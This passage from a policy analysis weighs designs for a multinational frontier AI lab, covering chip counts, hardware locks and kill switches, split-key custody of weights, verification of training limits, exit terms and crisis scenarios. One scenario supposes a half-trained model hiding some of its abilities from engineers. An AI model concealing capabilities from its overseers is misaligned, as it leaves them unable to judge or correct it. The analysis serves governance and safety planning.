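| United States | 1,079,000 | About 1.4 million | At least 19.4 million |
| China | 231,000 | – | – |
| G7 without the United States | 79,000 | – | – |
| Europe | – | About 123,000 | About 3.2 million |

The proportions are probably more reliable than the totals, because the two sources count different groups of countries and such databases miss many private clusters. Europe had about 9% of the American figure in early 2026 and would have at most 16% in 2030. Its whole stock in early 2026 was smaller than one American cluster, xAI's Colossus, had been a year earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

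Europe's chips could in theory train a large model if used together. At the H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 123,000 of them would need 94 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, they would need about eight months, with no chips left for anything else.

The official plans are much smaller than Leicht's project. Sieker (2025) describes 19 EU "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and five gigafactories with at least 100,000 each, for a total of roughly 975,000. That is less than the United States had in October 2025. Leicht wants about 3 million Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 7.5 million H100s at about two and a half H100s per chip. All the data centres Europe expects to have in 2030, including private ones, would supply less than half of that.

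### A switch that works after a seizure

MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to "kill switches" for the data centres, in case the United States takes them over once the lab has built AGI. He doesn't explain how the switches would work. A switch that sends a stop command would fail if the host country had already cut the data centre's network connection. The United States would also have access to the switches, so it could disconnect its own half of the lab and then turn off the half abroad. Stopping a data centre in another member's territory should therefore require at least two founders to act together.

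The safer design is for chips to stop unless they keep receiving permission. Belfield describes a version in which chips start a training run only after all the parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's more detailed version, each AI chip would have a security processor beside it that checks the chip's work against a set of rules. The manufacturer would load the approving governments' public keys during assembly, and the processor would accept new rules only if those governments had signed them. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip without valid new rules would lock itself.

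Three months between renewals would be far too long for a shared lab. If a host seized 1.5 million chips, half of Leicht's total, the day after a renewal, and each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in under eight days. The host could finish eleven training runs of that size before the chips locked. If permission to train lasted one day, the host could complete about an eighth of one run.

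If every approver must sign, one refusal eventually stops all the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly breaks the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign, so that everyone else's chips stop working. They suggest letting some of the approvers extend the old rules, but this creates another way to cheat. A few governments could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for chips they claimed to have lost. Possible remedies are to make chips report which rules they are running, or to have the signing devices number every signature so that two conflicting versions cannot both be valid.

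Aarne and Petrie also suggest a fallback, which they call a baseline ruleset and compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired would still run smaller computations that nobody could forbid. In a shared lab, the baseline could let hospitals go on using an approved model while new training stopped. A refusal to sign would then do much less harm, and members could accept short expiry periods more easily. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into the first generations of hardware, because a chip would have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

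None of this can be bought yet. Aarne and Petrie called their system "a proposed technology" in April 2025, and the first versions for AI chips might be improvised. When the first locks went on sale, almost all the world's chips would still lack them. A lab that bought its hardware now would have to rely on people at each site and on the split key for the weights.

The chipmaker is another weak point, because an American company that built the security processor could leave a hidden way to disable partners' chips, or to remove the restrictions on those in American data centres. Aarne and Petrie mention old suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Under the arrangement described earlier, each chip would have one security processor from each bloc, and it could lock whenever their outputs differed. Either bloc could then stop the chips,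 but neither could secretly keep them running.

### Dependence on American chips

An export ban on chips would undermine even a lab with no data centres in the United States. Leicht thinks Washington could impose one very easily, since it has the legal authority and nearly all the supply comes through Nvidia, which has plenty of American buyers. He doubts that a government that had just put export controls on frontier models would still allow chip sales to a rival project.

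A ban would not switch off chips that were already running, so it would do harm more slowly than losing access to a model. But the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If that trend continued, a shared lab that matched the leader on the day of the ban would have half the leader's computing power after nine months and about a sixth after two years.

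Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped the chip sales, the members would withhold the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips, along with raw materials, and memory chips if Japan or South Korea had joined. The threat is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the White House. Nvidia cannot make its products without these supplies, so it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the members' behalf. Leicht also points out that the members would be asking very little of Washington, which would only have to let an American company keep selling chips to a project that many Americans would expect to fail.

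That last point is his best argument, but it weakens as the project succeeds. Once the lab began to catch up, American intelligence agencies would have more reason to demand a ban, and Leicht concedes that they might get one. The members should therefore buy as many chips as they can while the project still looks harmless.

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the members. Chipmakers would keep the machines they already had, so American supply would shrink only gradually. TSMC in Taiwan, the largest buyer of the machines, makes Nvidia's chips, which the shared lab would also need. Washington could retaliate against ASML directly, because it builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has "only limited leverage" in the AI value chain.

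The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and a Dutch company would lose the sales while most other members lost little. Leicht also expects Washington to apply pressure through trade and security cooperation, and to offer individual governments private deals. Before relying on the shield, the members would need a fund to compensate whoever carries it out. The fund would probably also have to cover Dutch losses outside the chip industry, and Leicht's budget has no such item.

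The shield might still deter a ban, since Washington would also lose from a chip shortage and could avoid one by not imposing the ban. But Leicht himself calls it "a highly risky bet", partly because it uses up leverage that the members could otherwise trade for access.

In a US-led lab, partners could lose the same leverage when they signed. MacAskill lists a secure chip supply among the reasons for the United States to join, and suggests that partners might promise to supply it first. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would then have given up their best threat in exchange for seats in an organisation that the United States largely controls. The promise should lapse if Washington blocks chips for partners' data centres or seizes the lab's data centres.

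### How many sites?

Each additional training site makes it harder for one government to take everything but gives thieves another way in. Suppose the sites are equal in size, each is in a different country and holds a full copy of the model, and each has a 2% chance per year of having its copy stolen, as in the earlier example.

| Training sites | Chips that one host could seize | Yearly chance that a thief gets the model |
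|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 11% | 16.6% |

Going from one site to three cuts the share a host could seize by two-thirds and adds about four percentage points of theft risk. Going from three to nine cuts that share by another 22 percentage points but adds almost 11 points of theft risk. If the 2% figure is roughly right, three sites look like the best compromise.

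The comparison makes dispersal look better than it is in one respect, because someone could steal the weights over the connections between the sites. At the 16 gigabits a second that the example requires, a 2-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes to transfer. Members could not follow the encrypted-disk rule in the draft level 5 standard, and would instead have to pay for dedicated encrypted cables and constant monitoring at each end.

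For a US-led lab, one large training site in the United States and two in other founding countries might work, with a mixed staff at each. The United States could keep the half of the computing power that MacAskill offers it, provided that the chips could train models only with daily permission from several members. Until chips with such locks exist, a partner should assume that the United States could take the American half. There could be more sites that only run finished models, since they would not need the fast connections, but each would still hold a copy worth stealing.

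## What may members keep at home, and how can they leave?

How much a partner gives up by forgoing a national lab depends on which models it may still train at home, whether other members' companies have to stop too, and how quickly it could start again if it left.

### What the promise bans

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought leaves members a lot of room at first, because they may train any model below 10^27 FLOP without permission. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. A national firm could use more than 300 times as much compute, so Mistral could carry on much as it does now.

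Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so their limits are far lower. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which would rule out training another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. A technical body could grant exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. A shared lab probably doesn't need limits this strict, since its members only want to prevent rival frontier programmes.

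MacAskill's draft doesn't say how to count fine-tuning. If a national firm downloads an open model trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it for another 8 × 10^26, each run is below the limit, but the finished model has had 1.6 × 10^27 in total. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's weights as training, and set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further work on models that existed before the agreement. A shared lab could add up all the training a model has had, whoever did it, and exempt small additions so that hospitals and courts could still adapt models freely.

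The proposals differ in how they treat national firms. Leicht would spend about $25 billion to buy roughly half of the sector, including Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. He still thinks governments should encourage firms that trail the frontier where ordinary economic policy can do so, because these firms offer secure access and let customers train models on private data. Belfield would not ban private frontier training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the joint project first, and perhaps eventually only to it, for a set period. Companies could join the project, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own.

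### Do American companies have to stop too?

A promise that bound governments but not American companies would be of little value to a partner country. The United States could leave the shared lab and still have immediate access to frontier models from those companies, while the partner would have none for years. The companies would also compete with the lab for chips and researchers, and many of the best researchers might stay at companies where they own shares.

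The ban in MacAskill's summary would cover all frontier training outside the project, including training by OpenAI and Google. But his treaty text puts the obligation on "member countries" and doesn't mention the companies based in them. Scher and colleagues' wording is better for partners because it also requires each government to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from training above the limit.

Governments have made companies comply with treaties before. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. AI companies would be harder to restrict. Belfield notes that the technology sector accounts for about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He expects no administration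 would want to crash the stock market by preventing these firms from profiting from frontier AI.

His solution is to bring the companies in late, in the fourth of five phases, after a pilot project and several rounds of expansion. Since he expects each round to take one to two years, partners could wait years. They should therefore promise to stop national training only in that same phase, when the American companies stop. The United States might instead offer to let its companies train above the limit with the lab's approval. Partners could accept that if six of the nine founders had to approve each run, but under an ordinary majority the United States would be approving its own companies' runs.

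Even under equal rules, the two sides would be unequal in practice. The lab's contractor would probably be an American company, with the engineers, the code and the experience of running the whole project. If the lab broke up, that company might be training its next model within weeks.

### How a fixed limit wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing power. Scher and colleagues put the historical improvement at about threefold a year. If a result takes *C₀* operations when the members sign, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the same result takes

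*C* = *C₀* / *gᵗ*

The table starts from 10^27 FLOP and compares the threefold rate with an assumed sixfold rate. The chip counts are for a 116-day run in which each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Years after signing | At threefold a year | Chips needed | At sixfold a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 100,000 | 10^27 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 33,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 17,000 |
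| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3,700 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 460 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 410 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 13 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and a model that good might not fit on 13 chips. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the needed computing by a factor of about seven.

With a fixed limit, the models that members may train at home therefore become more dangerous every year. After three years at the threefold rate, a run just below 10^27 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP at signing. The permitted models would also fall further behind the shared lab's. If the lab's training runs grew fourfold a year, the low end of a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, they would be 64 times larger after three years. The limit would then no longer prevent misuse, and a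 national firm that complied with it could not stay competitive.

Lowering the limit would fix the safety problem but harm the partners. Changing the limit isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably lower it with its own majority and put a partner's national firm out of business. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A shared lab could use the same emergency power and require approval from six of the nine founders for any permanent change. Members could also agree at signing to lower the limit each year in line with measured efficiency gains, so that national firms could plan for it.

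### Could members check that the others had stopped?

Members could check the promise by tracking chips, since a large training run needs thousands of them. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers, and would update the register every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a government couldn't hide working chips by reporting them broken.

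Belfield would add usage reports from the largest data centres. In one method he describes, an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which protects companies' secrets but also means the auditor can't tell a chip training a secret model from one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first, which a defence ministry would strongly oppose.

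Registers also become less useful as training requires less compute. Suppose Europe's register missed 5% of the roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents the region had in early 2026, or 6,150 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these would need almost 13 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same chips could match the result of such a run in about six months. By Belfield's figures for a data centre with 16,000 H100s, the hidden chips would draw only about 10 megawatts, so they would be hard to spot from their electricity use.

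A government could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, or have a small team work on better algorithms, which needs few chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research and enforce the rules through interviews and protected whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Members of a shared lab would be unlikely to accept these restrictions because they want their own AI industries.

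The rules should also stop the leading state from blocking inspections of itself. Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections, which would require a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the governing council, which would begin with the United States and China, has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. In a shared lab, any two founders should be able to order an inspection, and the accused member should have no vote.

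### Reconstitution time and the hedge

The best available guide to how long a partner would need to rebuild after leaving is Leicht's guess that his joint project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. He assumes $500 billion, several governments and a large group of researchers hired from American labs, so a single country would need longer and might never succeed. Buildings may be the easiest part; Leicht notes that Germany built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

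A partner should compare the time it would need to rebuild with how long it keeps access after giving notice. If rebuilding takes 24 months and the treaty provides 12 months of continued access, the partner will spend a year without frontier models.

Notice periods also protect the members that stay, but only if the departing member must keep its commitments until the period ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed only one more day. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. A shared lab's treaty should require a member that suspends its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to leave, and should require inspections to continue until the last day.

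A national team and some chips kept at home as insurance are usually called a hedge. In the earlier invented example, a cut-off does damage worth 80. If a hedge costs 5 and reduces that damage to 40, the partner could join if it saw at least a 46% chance that the others would keep their word, instead of 56%. The hedge also makes the partner's threat to leave more believable, which gives it more influence inside the lab.

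The other members may still suspect a plan to cheat, but the treaty could satisfy both sides. Suppose inspectors would detect a restart within three months, and the other members would then need six months to respond by cutting off chips or restarting their own programmes. They could tolerate a partner that needs more than nine months to rebuild. If the treaty guarantees 18 months of access after notice, the partner is covered if it can rebuild in that time. Both sides could therefore accept a hedge that lets the partner rebuild in between nine and 18 months.

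But nobody can measure reconstitution time, and it shrinks as algorithms improve. The leading state's would be close to zero from the start, since the contractor and half the chips would be on its soil. Partners would in effect be asking for permission to hedge against a member that wouldn't need a hedge of its own.

The most useful hedge is probably engineers with experience at the shared lab. A team that trains only small models at home will forget, or never learn, how to run a very large one, but engineers who return after two years at the shared lab will know how. Leicht's plan also depends on people carrying knowledge with them, in his case researchers from American companies. He warns that this may not work for long, as labs divide up their knowledge more strictly and do more of the work with AI agents. A partner should therefore ask for a guaranteed number of posts in the teams that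 train the models, and declare its team at home so that inspectors can see how large it is.

### How France left two fighter projects

France has twice fallen back on a national programme after a joint one failed. In the early 1980s it was planning a fighter with Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain. It wanted a lighter aircraft that could fly from carriers, with the French company Dassault leading the design. The others refused, and France left in August 1985. Its former partners went on to build the Eurofighter.

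Dassault was already building a demonstrator by then, and it flew in July 1986, less than a year after the split. It used American engines because the French one wasn't ready. The finished Rafale only entered service with the French navy in 2001, so the hedge took about 16 years to give France a usable fighter. France could tolerate the wait because it had older fighters to fly in the meantime, and the Eurofighter was no quicker.

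In 2017 France and Germany started again with the Future Combat Air System, a €100 billion project that Spain later joined. It combined a new fighter with drones and a secure network called the "combat cloud". In 2019 Dassault and Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*, citing AeroTime. With Spain in the project, Airbus represented two of the three countries. Dassault insisted on effective control of the fighter, Airbus objected, and they also fought over intellectual property.

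The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Germany needed neither capability and questioned whether a new crewed fighter made sense for its air force at all, as Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. In June 2026 the two governments gave up on the joint aircraft but kept the network, which a German official called the project's "actual core" in AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026).

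France now plans a national successor to the Rafale that would fly conventional missions from 2040. The head of its air force, Jérôme Bellanger, told parliament in October that the work on stealth, drones and the cloud would carry over (Defense News, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*, 2026). Dassault's chief executive, who is not a neutral judge, says French industry can do it for well below €50 billion. Germany plans to choose in early 2027 between a British, Italian and Japanese project, which it could join only with those countries' consent, and a new one led by Airbus.

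France could name a date because it had kept a complete aircraft industry at home, with Dassault for airframes, Safran for engines and Thales for electronics. In an American-led AI lab, the United States would be in France's position, and most partners would be worse off than Germany, which still builds aircraft with others.

The hedge may also have contributed to the project's failure. A company that believes it can build the aircraft alone has less reason to compromise, although the two governments' requirements were so different that the project might have failed anyway. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blames the companies and says the founders spent too much time on the project's "ideological superstructure" and too little on contracts. He has an obvious interest in clearing the governments, but his point about contracts seems sound.

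### What happens when a member leaves

MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, expulsion or dissolution. However, any country that trains above the limit without permission would lose all AI-related trade, even if it had left. A partner could therefore leave the lab but would be punished for building a replacement. The partner should ask for an exception that would let it train its own models without losing trade if an independent panel finds that other members broke the treaty first.

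Members would also have to settle what a leaver takes with it.

| Exit term | Effect on the member that leaves | Does it spread capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited equity | Loses its investment | No |
| Continued paid access | Keeps using the models for a fixed period | Hardly, if the lab keeps the weights |
| Last copy of the model | Can run one model indefinitely | Yes, and the copy helps it build the next one |
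| Chips on its soil | Can train and run models at once | Yes |
| Return or destruction of weights | Loses its copy | No, but nobody can verify it |
| Staff restrictions | Gets its engineers back late, or with limits on their work | No, they slow the spread |

Leicht has a good reason to rely on forfeiture, since he expects Washington to tempt individual members away with data-centre investments and exemptions from export controls. But forfeiture punishes partners equally whether they leave because the others cheated them or because they got a better offer. The panel's finding could also determine whether a departing partner had good cause and should get a refund.

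Belfield's plan makes leaving cheaper because members would decide on each new cluster separately, every one to two years, so a dissatisfied partner could drop out before paying for the next one. That suits a cautious government, but it makes the budget less certain for the other members.

Continued paid access is the safest way to cover the reconstitution time, because the lab can still see and refuse dangerous requests. But the departing partner would depend on the members it had just quarrelled with. Giving it a last copy of the model would end that dependence but create a larger problem for everyone else, because the partner would hold an unsupervised frontier model and could use the model's coding agents to write the software for a successor. A sealed machine would be a reasonable compromise if engineers can make one that a government can't open.

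Chips matter at least as much as weights. If a lab had 3 million chips and spread the half that MacAskill would place outside the United States evenly over eight partners, each would host about 190,000. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, that is enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months. A government that left would control the building, so the lab might never get its chips back. Partners that host a large site would have a much better way out than those that host none, so partners without a site should ask for longer access in return.

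Rules on returning or destroying the weights add little, since a government can keep a hidden copy and nobody can prove that it hasn't. The split key works better because when a founder leaves, the remaining eight can encrypt the weights again under a new key. The departing founder's share can then help decrypt only old files, and only when combined with five more shares.

Staff restrictions would slow the spread of know-how, which keys cannot protect. The lab could bar engineers from frontier work for a year after they leave, or forbid them to disclose certain methods, as governments do with nuclear secrets. But a long ban on frontier work would defeat the purpose of the partner's hedge, and researchers may refuse to join a lab that could stop them from working at home. A ban on disclosing a short list of the most dangerous methods seems easier to defend.

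Expulsion needs stricter rules than withdrawal because the member doesn't choose it. MacAskill lists "enforcement" among the major decisions, and in the worst case the United States could take those alone. A fair procedure would require a panel to establish the facts and six of the other eight founders to agree. The lab could begin by suspending the member's access to restricted functions, such as cyberattack tools. Speed matters when a member is leaking secrets, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within days of Turkey's first delivery from Russia. The lab could respond that quickly with a suspension, without expelling the member.

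An expelled member also has a grievance and no reason to keep its promise. MacAskill's status of "good standing" could give it a reason. An expelled country that still refrained from frontier training would keep the benefits of that status, which it would risk losing by starting a secret programme.

Dissolution is the most dangerous case, because the members would have to divide everything at once. If each of the nine founders received a copy of the latest model, there would be nine potential frontier programmes. If everything stayed where it was, the host would keep the best data centres and the contractor. The rules for dissolution would also affect members' behaviour long before then, since a partner that expected a copy, or a host that expected to keep the lab, might try to break it up.

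The treaty should therefore set a default that no member prefers to continuing the lab. Training would stop, the weights would stay locked under the split key, and models already in public use would keep running for a fixed period, such as two years, while members made other arrangements. Members could also put the inspections and the limit on national training in a separate agreement that survives the lab, as France and Germany kept the combat cloud after giving up the aircraft. But a host that had decided to end the lab on its own terms might take the weights before the default took effect.

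## Which combinations of rights hold up in a crisis?

Negotiators will offer a partner a package of rights, and a weak term in the package can undermine a strong one. For example, a veto over releasing the weights is worth much less if the host can cut off the partner's access for using it.

The table compares five packages. The first four follow the plans of Belfield, MacAskill, Leicht and Bostrom, with the most likely setting wherever a plan leaves a gap. The fifth, the full-copy package, is a benchmark in which MacAskill's Intelsat-type lab gives every founder the weights of each finished model.

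| | US-led partnership | Intelsat-type lab | Lab without the US | Open investment | Full copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | None; the US decides | US 52%, eight partners 15% | Members only; no rule proposed | By class of share | As Intelsat-type |
| **Vetoes** | None | Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | None over the research | Few for foreign holders | As Intelsat-type, but only at joint sites |
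| **Custody** | Host | Split key, six of nine | The lab, in several countries | The company | Every founder |
| **Access** | Over a network, or through licensed operators | Over a network | Members first, paying outsiders below them | Whatever the company may sell | Free use of the current model |
| **Data centres** | All in the US | Half in the US | Several member countries | Mostly in the host state | Half in the US |
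| **Exit** | Before each new cluster | No clause; training limit still applies | Member loses its stake | Sell the shares | Leaver keeps its last copy |

### The host bars foreign users

An order like the one of June 2026 would work in the US-led partnership just as it did on Anthropic. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence even for a "domestic transfer" of the models. It also quotes a source who said officials had earlier discussed banning foreign nationals from working on such models, as part of an executive order on AI. The idea never reached a draft, but partners should not assume the June order was a one-off.

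The Intelsat-type lab protects partners better against a ban on all of them than against a ban on one. A ban on all eight could lead six of them to use their key shares together, but after a ban on Japan alone, the other seven would still have their service and a good reason not to risk losing it. An American government that had learned from June would therefore target one country at a time.

The United States would not host any part of Leicht's proposed lab, so it could only restrict the lab's supplies, by blocking chips or the American coding agents the lab would need until it had its own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. A member that hosted a site could bar the others from it, but they would still have the remaining sites. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that members with differing interests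 make blanket withholding harder to sustain. That is plausible when access is withheld from everyone, but it does little to protect a single member in a dispute with the rest.

Foreign shareholders would have fared no better than foreign customers. Anthropic said publicly that applying the government's reasoning across the industry would essentially halt new releases, but the company still had to comply.

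The order would hardly affect a partner with a full copy for the first few months. Everyone else would fall back on models they could download. After the June order, Sridhar Vembu, the former chief executive of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to use smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic disables Mythos, Fable models over US govt's foreign access ban*). Such models would become a poorer substitute as a successful shared lab pulled ahead of them.

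### The host seizes the data centres

If the host seized the lab, the US-led partnership would end. Partners could refuse to pay for the next cluster, but that would give them little leverage, because the host would no longer be asking for their money.

Giving every partner a full copy of the current model holds up well in a crisis because it gives the host less reason to seize the lab. The host would gain the chips and the buildings, but every partner would already have the model. This protection lasts until the host trains its next model.

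The Intelsat-type lab relies on its split key and its kill switches, which MacAskill leaves undescribed. Bostrom suggests a more precise version for his company. Each of *M* countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the American data centres, which keep running only while at least *N* messages arrive. The number of countries that must refuse in order to stop the machines is then

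*k* = *M* − *N* + 1

With eight partners and *N* = 3, it takes six refusals to stop the lab. With *N* = 7, two are enough, but the lab would also stop if two capitals lost their connection. Either way, the host's engineers have physical access to the machines and could try to remove the check. Until chipmakers build the check into the hardware, it would delay a seizure by however long removing it takes.

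Bostrom adds a cruder deterrent: partner governments could retaliate by seizing the data centres on their own soil. This gives Washington something to lose, but without model weights or engineers the partners would mostly gain expensive chips. The threat is much stronger if the partners can also decrypt a model to run there.

In a joint lab without the United States, a country hosting one of five equal sites could seize a fifth of the chips and a working copy of the model being trained. The other members would keep most of the lab but would have a new competitor.

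### Thieves break into one site

If each site carries a 2% yearly risk, as assumed earlier, the packages rank in the opposite order, from 2% for the US-led partnership's single site to 16.6% for nine full copies. A lab without the United States that trained at five sites would face a 9.6% risk. That figure is probably too low, because the lab would lack the protection of American agencies and Leicht's budget covers only "somewhat secure" data centres.

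No package of rights lets the members recover a stolen model. They can close the site, warn the owners of vulnerable software and change the keys. These steps protect later models but not the stolen one.

The packages differ more in what happens to the member that was robbed. In the US-led partnership, Washington could cut off that member's access the same day, and in the Intelsat-type lab the American majority could probably do the same. South Korea could therefore lose access after a burglary in Seoul, even if its security was not to blame.

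Immunity could also hinder the investigation. Bostrom doubts that an international lab could prevent espionage when its staff come from all over the world and some may have diplomatic protection. Partners want immunity because it keeps the host's police out of the building, but that would also protect a spy. The treaty could require the lab to lift immunity for a theft inquiry, but only at the request of an independent panel, so that the host cannot invent a theft as an excuse to search the offices.

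### A training run turns dangerous and members disagree

Suppose engineers find a half-trained model hiding some of its abilities. Five governments want to stop the run, and four want to finish it because a rival is close behind.

Belfield's partnership would decide fastest because only one government decides, and he expects consultation with allies to improve that decision. He ranks the allied project above private and national ones on five of seven properties, including safety, but second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and he assumes that the consulted allies have some influence. If Washington wanted to finish the run, the five objectors could only complain or leave.

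MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, would require the lab to follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out in advance the safeguards each danger calls for. Members would have to approve the policy by a supermajority. This is useful in a crisis because governments would have agreed on the rule before they knew which of them it would inconvenience. But the draft doesn't specify who decides whether a model has crossed a line in the policy. If that is an ordinary decision, the United States would make it alone. The kill switches create the opposite problem, because the text doesn't require founders to act together, so any one of the nine might be able to use them.

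Bostrom thinks that regulation would be too slow for a period of very rapid progress, and that executives would need the discretion that field commanders have. To keep some oversight, he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, perhaps with the president present when the stakes are high. But the task force would belong to the host government, so a foreign shareholder with a fifth of the company would not attend.

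Leicht also leaves the decision to the lab's leaders, since his project czars have no veto.

Giving every member a full copy of the model works worst in this crisis. The members could vote to halt the joint run, but any government that disagreed could continue alone from the last finished model, with nobody monitoring it.

### One member takes a better offer and leaves

This may be the most likely crisis for a lab without the United States. Leicht doubts that anyone could count on a close American ally such as Britain to refuse a generous offer from Washington.

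One departure can cause others. Suppose eight governments split a $500 billion lab equally, each paying $62.5 billion, and each thinks membership is worth $75 billion. If one leaves before anyone has paid, the others pay $71.4 billion each, which is still less than membership is worth to them. If a second leaves, the price rises to $83.3 billion and nobody should stay. If all eight had irrevocably paid half in advance, the six remaining after two departures would each have to find another $41.7 billion, for a total of $72.9 billion, and the lab would survive. This is the best argument for Leicht's rule that a country that leaves forfeits what it has put in.

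The United States would have less reason to lure partners out of a lab it leads. It might instead offer one of them a private trade deal in exchange for its vote. In the Intelsat-type lab, where the United States needs the votes of five other founders to make a major decision, a partner that stays and votes as Washington asks could harm the others more than one that leaves.

Under Bostrom's proposal, shareholders can leave by selling their shares, which harms no one but also means they have no commitment to stay. If each member country holds a full copy of the model, a country that leaves can take the current version to its new allies.

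### Rights that conflict and rights that reinforce each other

If unlocking the weights takes six of the nine founders, any four can keep them locked, but those four could also cut off the AI service that hospitals use. The lab could reduce this conflict by using two split keys. New models and training runs would still need six founders to agree, while approved models on sealed machines would need only three. Seven founders would then have to refuse before the service stopped, so a partner in a quarrel with the host would need only two other founders to keep the service running in its hospitals.

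The lower threshold makes theft only slightly easier. If thieves have a 2% yearly chance of stealing each share, their chance of stealing three in the same year is about 0.06%, far below the risk of a break-in at a site where the model runs. The greater danger is that three friendly governments could use the key to unlock the weights for themselves, so the scheme depends on the sealed machines accepting the key only to run the approved model.

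Vetoes slow a lab down even when nobody uses them. Ten consecutive two-week approvals would take 20 weeks, longer than the lead of about four months that closed models had over open ones in 2026. Three would take six weeks, and the lab could do much of its testing in that time. A partner that adds minor matters to the reserved list may therefore lose the lead it paid for.

A treaty can allow easy exit without weakening commitment if it refunds members who leave because they were cheated but not those who were bought off. The panel that decides on refunds would have to rule before the member's notice period ended, or the threat of forfeiture would also deter cheated members from leaving.

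Other rights are worth more together:

- **Sealed machines at home and a reserved vote on releasing weights.** A partner whose hospitals run on a sealed machine has little reason to demand its own full copy or to support an open release. The vote, in turn, stops a majority from publishing weights that the seals were built to protect. The machine also makes the vote freer, because the host cannot answer a "no" by switching off the hospitals.
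- **Observers and the right to halt.** A halt depends on having people in the building, and without it those people could only write home.
- **Inspections and a small national team.** Members can tolerate a partner's hedge if they can see how large it is.

### A mixed design

These pairs suggest a lab closest to the Intelsat type that borrows from the others. On reserved matters, a proposal would need the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points and the consent of six of the nine founders. The only reserved matters would be releasing weights, loosening refusals, changing who holds the keys, lowering the limit on national training, and using a model against a member or for weapons of mass destruction. Any two founders could halt a run for 72 hours.

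The United States would host one large training site and partner countries would host two, and training would need daily permission. The other six founders would have sealed machines for hospitals, power grids and defence, and reserved capacity over the network for everything else. A country that left would keep paid access for 18 months but lose its stake unless the panel found that others had broken the treaty. Promises to supply the United States with chip-making equipment would lapse after a seizure or a cut-off.

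This design would handle a member's departure well, because the departing member would take no readable weights and the money it had already paid would stay. It would also stop a dangerous run quickly, though a long dispute over whether to restart would be hard for the panel to handle. If the host barred one partner, that partner's essential services would continue, but its companies would lose the network service and its sealed machines would get no updates.

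Its risk of theft depends on whether the seals work. If they don't, thieves can target nine sites and the yearly risk is 16.6%, no better than with full copies. If the seals cut the risk at each of the six home sites from 2% to 0.2%, the total falls to 7%, most of it from the three training sites.

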